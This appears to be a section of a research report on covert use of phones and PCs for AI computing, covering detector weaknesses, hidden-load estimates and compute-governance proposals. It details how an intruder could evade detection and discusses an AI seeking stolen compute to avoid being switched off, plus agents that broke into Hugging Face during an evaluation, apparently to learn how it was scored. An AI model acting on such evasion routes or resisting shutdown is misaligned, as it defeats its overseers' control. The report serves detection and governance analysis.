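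The most useful measurements in that test were of memory and the file system, which is surprising because mining is mainly computation. The data came from two recordings, one of normal activity and one of mining. If they also differed in something irrelevant, such as how full the disk was, the software could have learned to detect that difference rather than mining. Ruling this out would require repeating the test on other computers.

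### Could background AI confuse a mining detector?

AI running on the NPU shouldn't interfere much with a detector that examines each program on the CPU. Hashing is poorly suited to an NPU, so a miner would normally run on the CPU or GPU.

AI that runs on the CPU is more likely to be mistaken for mining. Software running a language model usually divides each matrix among several cores, which finish at about the same time and then start on the next matrix. The detector that Gomes and Correia built could therefore register a load as even as a miner's.

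Running a language model might even set off the instruction counter. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so software has to separate pairs of weights before multiplying them, typically with a shift. If one shift instruction handles 32 bytes of weights, a 3.5 GB model needs about 110 million shifts per token. At 10 tokens a second, that is 66 billion a minute, or 26 times the alarm threshold. This assumes that the counter includes instructions that work on many numbers at once. Lachtar and colleagues list no language model among their everyday applications, so their false alarm rate may not hold on a PC that runs one.

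Counting rotations separately would probably solve this. Rotations made up about a quarter of the instructions counted for Monero, or 83 billion in an hour. None of the five everyday applications with the highest totals reached 250 million rotations. More local AI may therefore force developers to retrain or adjust mining detectors, but it doesn't remove the difference those detectors rely on.

### Why unauthorized AI lacks a signature

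A mining detector flags mining whether or not the computer's owner allowed it, because an owner who mines coins on their own PC produces the same signature as an intruder. The alarm is useful only because few people mine on their home computers, so any mining there is suspicious.

AI inference on a new phone or PC is not suspicious in itself. Photo indexing, message summaries and an intruder's language model all consist mainly of the same multiplications and additions, so a high reading on a counter for those operations would not show whether the work was authorized.

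Gangwal and colleagues tested only one currency for each mining algorithm, leaving out Bitcoin Cash because it uses the same hash function as Bitcoin. They also tested three Bitcoin mining programs from different developers, and detection software trained on one recognized the other two almost perfectly. This helps in catching unfamiliar mining programs, because the profile depends on the algorithm rather than the program. For AI, it suggests that a profile could identify the model but not the person using it.

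Identifying the model would still help. Gangwal and colleagues could tell one currency from another with nearly 99% accuracy, and different kinds of AI model may be just as distinct. A language model rereads its weights continually while generating text, whereas a photo model processes a picture in milliseconds. If a PC had only photographs to index but its NPU read several gigabytes of weights ten times a second all night, the owner would have good reason to investigate.

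Such a detector would face obstacles that mining detectors largely avoided. Only a few mining algorithms are in wide use, and a new one has to become public before anyone can profit from it, so defenders have time to learn its profile. By contrast, anyone can publish a new AI model at any time. A retrained copy of an existing model performs the same operations on different numbers, so its profile would hardly change. An intruder who used the model already built into the device would produce exactly the expected profile.

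The hardware may not provide the necessary readings either. On the Snapdragon phone chip that Xin and colleagues examined, the operating system doesn't monitor the NPU's memory traffic. Profiles would probably also differ between NPUs, as they did between two Intel chips.

### What could still give it away

An intruder who brings a model has to store it, and a file of several gigabytes can attract attention, as Chrome's did. A company could keep a list of approved model files and search for others. Home users have no such list, and more of their legitimate programs now include models. If the intruder uses a model that the browser or operating system has already installed, there is no extra model file to find.

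The name of the program that calls the model, where the operating system records it, is probably the best remaining clue, but its usefulness depends on what that program normally does. In 2022 a text editor had no reason to occupy a whole processor, so a miner running inside Notepad looked out of place. Microsoft has since added AI writing tools to Notepad, so a short burst of inference under that name would now look normal, although hours of it at night would still be strange.

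Timing helps detection because legitimate background AI usually runs in response to a trigger, such as a new file, message or update. A model that runs for hours on a PC without one is suspicious. If the intruder is selling answers to other people, the load may also follow the customers' working day rather than the owner's. Timing is a much weaker clue on a computer whose owner leaves AI agents running overnight.

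The intruder also has to get the results out, but the transfer is too small to notice by its size. A model running at the 13.6 tokens a second that Cai and colleagues measured on a phone's NPU would generate about 1.2 million tokens a day. At four bytes each, that is 4.7 MB, about the size of one or two photographs.

The destination of a device's network traffic may be more revealing. Miners usually work through pools, which combine many people's computing power and share the rewards. Ten pools accounted for 84% of the business in early 2019, according to Gangwal and colleagues, so a network administrator could watch for connections to a short list of addresses. No comparable list exists for unauthorized AI, because its answers could go to any server. Encryption usually hides the content of the traffic, but the administrator can still see which server a device contacts and when.

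A connection to an unknown server is weak evidence of unauthorized computing, since ordinary apps contact many servers, but it is stronger evidence when a program that doesn't need the network connects while running local inference. For example, a photo indexer that exchanges small messages with an unfamiliar server every time the NPU becomes busy is worth investigating, even if its energy use is normal.

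## How much computing could be taken unnoticed, and would it matter?

A million phones, each writing text with a small language model for 10% of the day, would do about as much arithmetic as three Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-center chip. Work that suits an NPU better could raise the total to the equivalent of hundreds of H100s, but it would drain nearly a full battery charge from each phone every day. Stolen phone time is therefore somewhat useful for running small models but almost useless for training large ones. Most proposals to limit AI development don't restrict phones and PCs, although that will be harder to justify if training keeps needing less computing.

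### What NPU time is good for

NPUs are useful for running trained neural networks with low-precision weights, such as small language models, speech transcribers and image classifiers. Hao and colleagues found that phone NPUs have spare capacity in their matrix units but are inefficient at general-purpose computation.

NPUs are poorly suited to hashing, the computation that cryptocurrency miners run. Hashing relies largely on shifts and rotations, not the multiplications an NPU is built for. An NPU also usually rounds its numbers, which a neural network can tolerate, but a single wrong digit makes a hash worthless.

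Training a large model takes far more memory than a phone has. For every weight, the computer also stores the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 24 GB for a model with 1.5 billion weights, while running the same model at 4 bits per weight takes 0.75 GB. The Galaxy S24 Ultra that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested has 12 GB of memory. Phones do train some models, such as Gboard's, but those are a tiny fraction of this size.

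Large-scale training also needs fast links, because the chips keep exchanging corrections. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares an H100, which exchanges data with other chips at 900 GB per second, with a gaming card limited to 64 GB per second. The H100's link is more than 100,000 times faster than the average American home's upload speed, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts at 57 megabits per second.

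### A million phones

Suppose someone controls a million phones and uses each for 10% of the time, so that 100,000 are working at any moment. Each writes 10 tokens a second with a model of 1.5 billion weights, roughly what a Galaxy S24 Ultra managed once it had warmed up. A token takes about two operations per weight, so the total is:

100,000 × 10 × 3 billion = 3 × 10^15 operations per second

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an H100's peak as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the phones match three H100s running at peak. In practice, H100s also fall short of their peak. If they reached a third of it, the phones would match nine.

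If the work instead used all of a 40-TOPS NPU in each phone, the same phones would deliver 4 × 10^18 operations per second. That equals about 2,000 H100 chips, each of which peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers.

Memory bandwidth explains most of this gap of more than a thousandfold. To write each token, the NPU must read all 0.75 GB of the model's weights, and the phone NPU that Cai and colleagues tested read from memory at about 40 GB per second. It could therefore write at most 53 tokens a second, which takes 0.16 trillion operations a second, or 1/250 of its rating. Heat and imperfect software account for the remaining factor of about five. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested an NPU module rated at 40 TOPS. It wrote 6.9 tokens a second, which used 0.05% of its rated speed, and they also identify memory bandwidth as the main bottleneck.

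The phones could do more computing if they used each weight several times each time they read it from memory. Hao and colleagues do this by having a small model write several answers to one question at once and then using the best, which fills matrix units that would otherwise be idle. A matrix unit with 32 rows could in principle work on 32 answers at once. Each weight is reused even more when the model reads text.

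| What each phone does for 10% of the time | Operations per second, all phones | Equivalent H100s at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one answer at a time | 3 × 10^15 | 3 (16-bit) |
| Writes 32 answers at once, with no loss of speed | 10^17 | about 100 (16-bit) |
| Reads text at the speed measured on a Xiaomi 15 | 1.4 × 10^18 | about 700 (8-bit) |
| Keeps a 40-TOPS NPU completely full | 4 × 10^18 | about 2,000 (8-bit) |

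The last row is an upper limit that no real program would reach. The second row is also optimistic, because each extra answer needs its own working memory and produces more heat.

### How much of it would go unnoticed

Using 10% of a phone's time, or 2.4 hours a day, would take a substantial share of its battery. Tummalapalli and colleagues measured 1.6 watts while the model was writing. At that power, 2.4 hours would use 3.8 watt-hours, about a fifth of a Pixel 8's battery. Reading text at full speed draws about 7 watts, which would use nearly the whole battery in the same time.

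A hidden load of 0.5 watt-hours a day is harder to notice. Someone who sees only a phone's daily energy total might need between nine days and about a year to find it, depending on how much the owner's use varies. At that level, a million phones generating text would match less than half the output of one H100. This estimate uses a power draw of 1.6 watts, which includes the phone's ordinary idle power, so the true figure could be up to twice as high. If the phones only processed input text, they would match about 20 H100s at 8-bit precision.

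A more cautious intruder would get very little computing. If an observer knows a phone's normal average daily energy use only to within 0.3 watt-hours, an extra load of 0.06 watt-hours a day has a 10% chance of pushing the average above the normal range. A million phones each carrying that load would together match about a twentieth of an H100 when generating text, or two or three H100s when processing it.

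If each phone had a 10% chance of exceeding the normal range, about 100,000 out of a million would exceed it. Most owners would never check, but one security researcher who identified the program could tell everyone else what to look for. Using more phones therefore makes the intruder more likely to be discovered.

These limits apply to someone who can see only total energy use. A phone on a charger could work much harder without its owner noticing any battery drain, while a list of running programs could expose even a tiny load. An intruder could get more computing from a PC than from a phone. A laptop's RTX 4050 graphics card generated 132 tokens a second with the same model, so about 76,000 such laptops, also used 10% of the time, would match the million phones.

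### Who would want it?

A criminal seeking money would earn very little by selling a small model's output. The million phones would generate about 86 billion tokens a day. At an illustrative price of 2 cents per million tokens, that would bring in about $1,700 a day, or 5 cents per phone per month, before the cost of finding customers. The cryptojacking estimate in the previous section was 17 cents per victim per month. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so even nine would cost less than $300,000. Anyone able to break into a million phones could probably make more from the accounts and payment details on them.

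Malware can also use a model already on the victim's machine, which may be worth more to a criminal than selling the machine's computing power. Such malware would need the model only briefly, so it would be hard to detect from its energy use.

An AI system acting without permission might want stolen computing so that its developer could not switch it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this problem for training spread across volunteers' machines, where regulators have no single point of control. Phones are poorly suited to running a large model, though. A model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, takes up about 200 GB at 4 bits per weight. If each phone could spare 6 GB, the model would fill 34 phones, and every token would have to pass through all of them. At a tenth of a second per hop, the network delay alone would be over three seconds per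 token.

Such a system could run smaller models on phones as helpers, but servers would be a much better target. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, so they apparently weren't after computing power.

Phones are least useful to a developer avoiding a limit on training, because they have neither the memory nor the links to train a large model at anything close to their combined rate of 4 × 10^18 operations per second. That rate assumes full use of their NPUs. At that rate, they would take about three days to reach 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run.

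Such a developer could buy a few servers instead. Rahman modeled training on groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents, each with an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Each group trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the groups average their changes, which reduces the data they have to exchange. Rahman estimates that a developer with two such groups (32 H100s) could pass 10^24 operations within about two years, at a cost of $1.6 million.

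Rahman estimates that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost $31 million and one of 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion. The models would also be weaker than those operation counts suggest, because each group can hold only a model of limited size and ends up training it for too long. After adjusting for this, Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would only match a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a single data center. This weakens the paper's conclusion that scattered training can match current frontier models.

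The same estimates show why phones would do worse. Rahman's groups each have at least 1,280 GB of memory, over 100 times as much as a phone. Averaging many copies is the largest source of waste in most of the runs, and the published experiments behind the model used no more than 16 copies. Slowing the connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second also raises the cost of reaching 10^25 operations about 90-fold.

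### Why proposals leave phones and PCs out

Shavit's 2023 framework for verifying limits on training covers only specialized data-center chips. Inspectors would check a sample of these chips for saved snapshots of the models they had trained. Shavit leaves out personal devices partly because large-scale training on consumer chips was so inefficient, and partly because enforcing rules on personal computers would mean surveillance of individual citizens, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

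Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the general case for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large-scale AI is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a great deal of power, and very few companies can make the chips. None of this applies to a phone, and they accept that small-scale computing probably needs other approaches.

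Later proposals mostly keep the exemption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips from the factory and excluding facilities that couldn't support a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think pooled gaming cards could be a serious problem for verification and privacy, but they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to discover a project that pooled them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log and disclose how they use their own computing, measured in GPU-hours. The log would include hacked phones only if the company chose to report them.

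The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is less clear about personal devices. It counts NPUs as AI chips and requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. That limit is partly meant to spare ordinary people, who very rarely own that much hardware.

However, a large office could exceed the limit by accident. The treaty measures capacity as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input, which comes to 253,184 trillion for 16 H100s. A 40-TOPS NPU using 8-bit numbers scores 320 trillion, so about 790 Copilot+ PCs would reach the limit. The treaty treats chips in one place as a cluster, even if they don't work together, and gives servers "residing in the same building" as an example.

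This is probably an oversight. The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, which a laptop processor is not, and leaves the exact definition to an annex. But an exemption for offices would need careful wording, because it is useful that the same arithmetic covers a network of 800 hacked phones. The treaty also counts chips as a cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are.

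Rahman suggests a narrower memory test that would count only the high-bandwidth memory found in data-center chips. Phones and ordinary PCs don't have it. A 1,280 GB limit would reduce the largest model an unregistered group could hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion, and raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP training run by roughly half.

### If training gets cheaper

The exemption depends on dangerous models needing more computing than personal devices can supply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Inspectors would have to lower the minimum size of cluster they monitor at the same rate to give the same assurance. If that minimum started at 16 H100s, it would fall to the computing power of a single Copilot+ PC in about six years.

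They conclude that ordinary computers "would eventually become dangerous" if this trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try, so their treaty also restricts research into more efficient training. Anyone who rejects that restriction has to give up either the privacy of personal computers or the assurance that nobody is training a dangerous model.

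Evidence from December 2026 strengthens the concern. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies only above that number. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing the models took. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

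IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He wants rules to also depend on a model's abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the first writer called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more computing, and that the effect depends on how much computing dangerous abilities require. He guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would take about 10^26 operations, even with the newest methods.

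Even so, more efficient training would make small clusters of data-center chips a problem long before phones. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Rahman estimates that a developer could already do a run of that size with two groups of servers. Outsiders' training runs over the internet have also gone well beyond small experiments. The largest that Rahman lists, Covenant-72B, trained 73 billion weights using 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

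Several authors expect distributed training to spread to consumer hardware. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of smaller actors could train capable models if developers can split the work into pieces that fit consumer machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade if scattered training continues to scale. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training spread across several clusters from training by a community of volunteers, which policy debates often confuse. Successful training across clusters of data-center chips is weak evidence that volunteers could train models on phones.

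Shavit anticipated that consumer chips could be used for large-scale training. He suggested looking for undeclared data centers, regulating the high-capacity switches that connect many chips, or adding monitoring hardware to consumer chips. The first two would work against a warehouse full of gaming cards, but not against hacked phones or PCs in people's homes. The third would involve the intrusion that his framework was meant to avoid.

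Limits on training also do little once a dangerous model exists. Shavit notes that people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small, scattered deployments could together rival a large one while each is too small to detect. Phones could contribute only if the dangerous model were small enough to fit on them, or if someone found a much faster way to split a large one across many phones. Gaming PCs would become useful first because they have faster memory and mains power.
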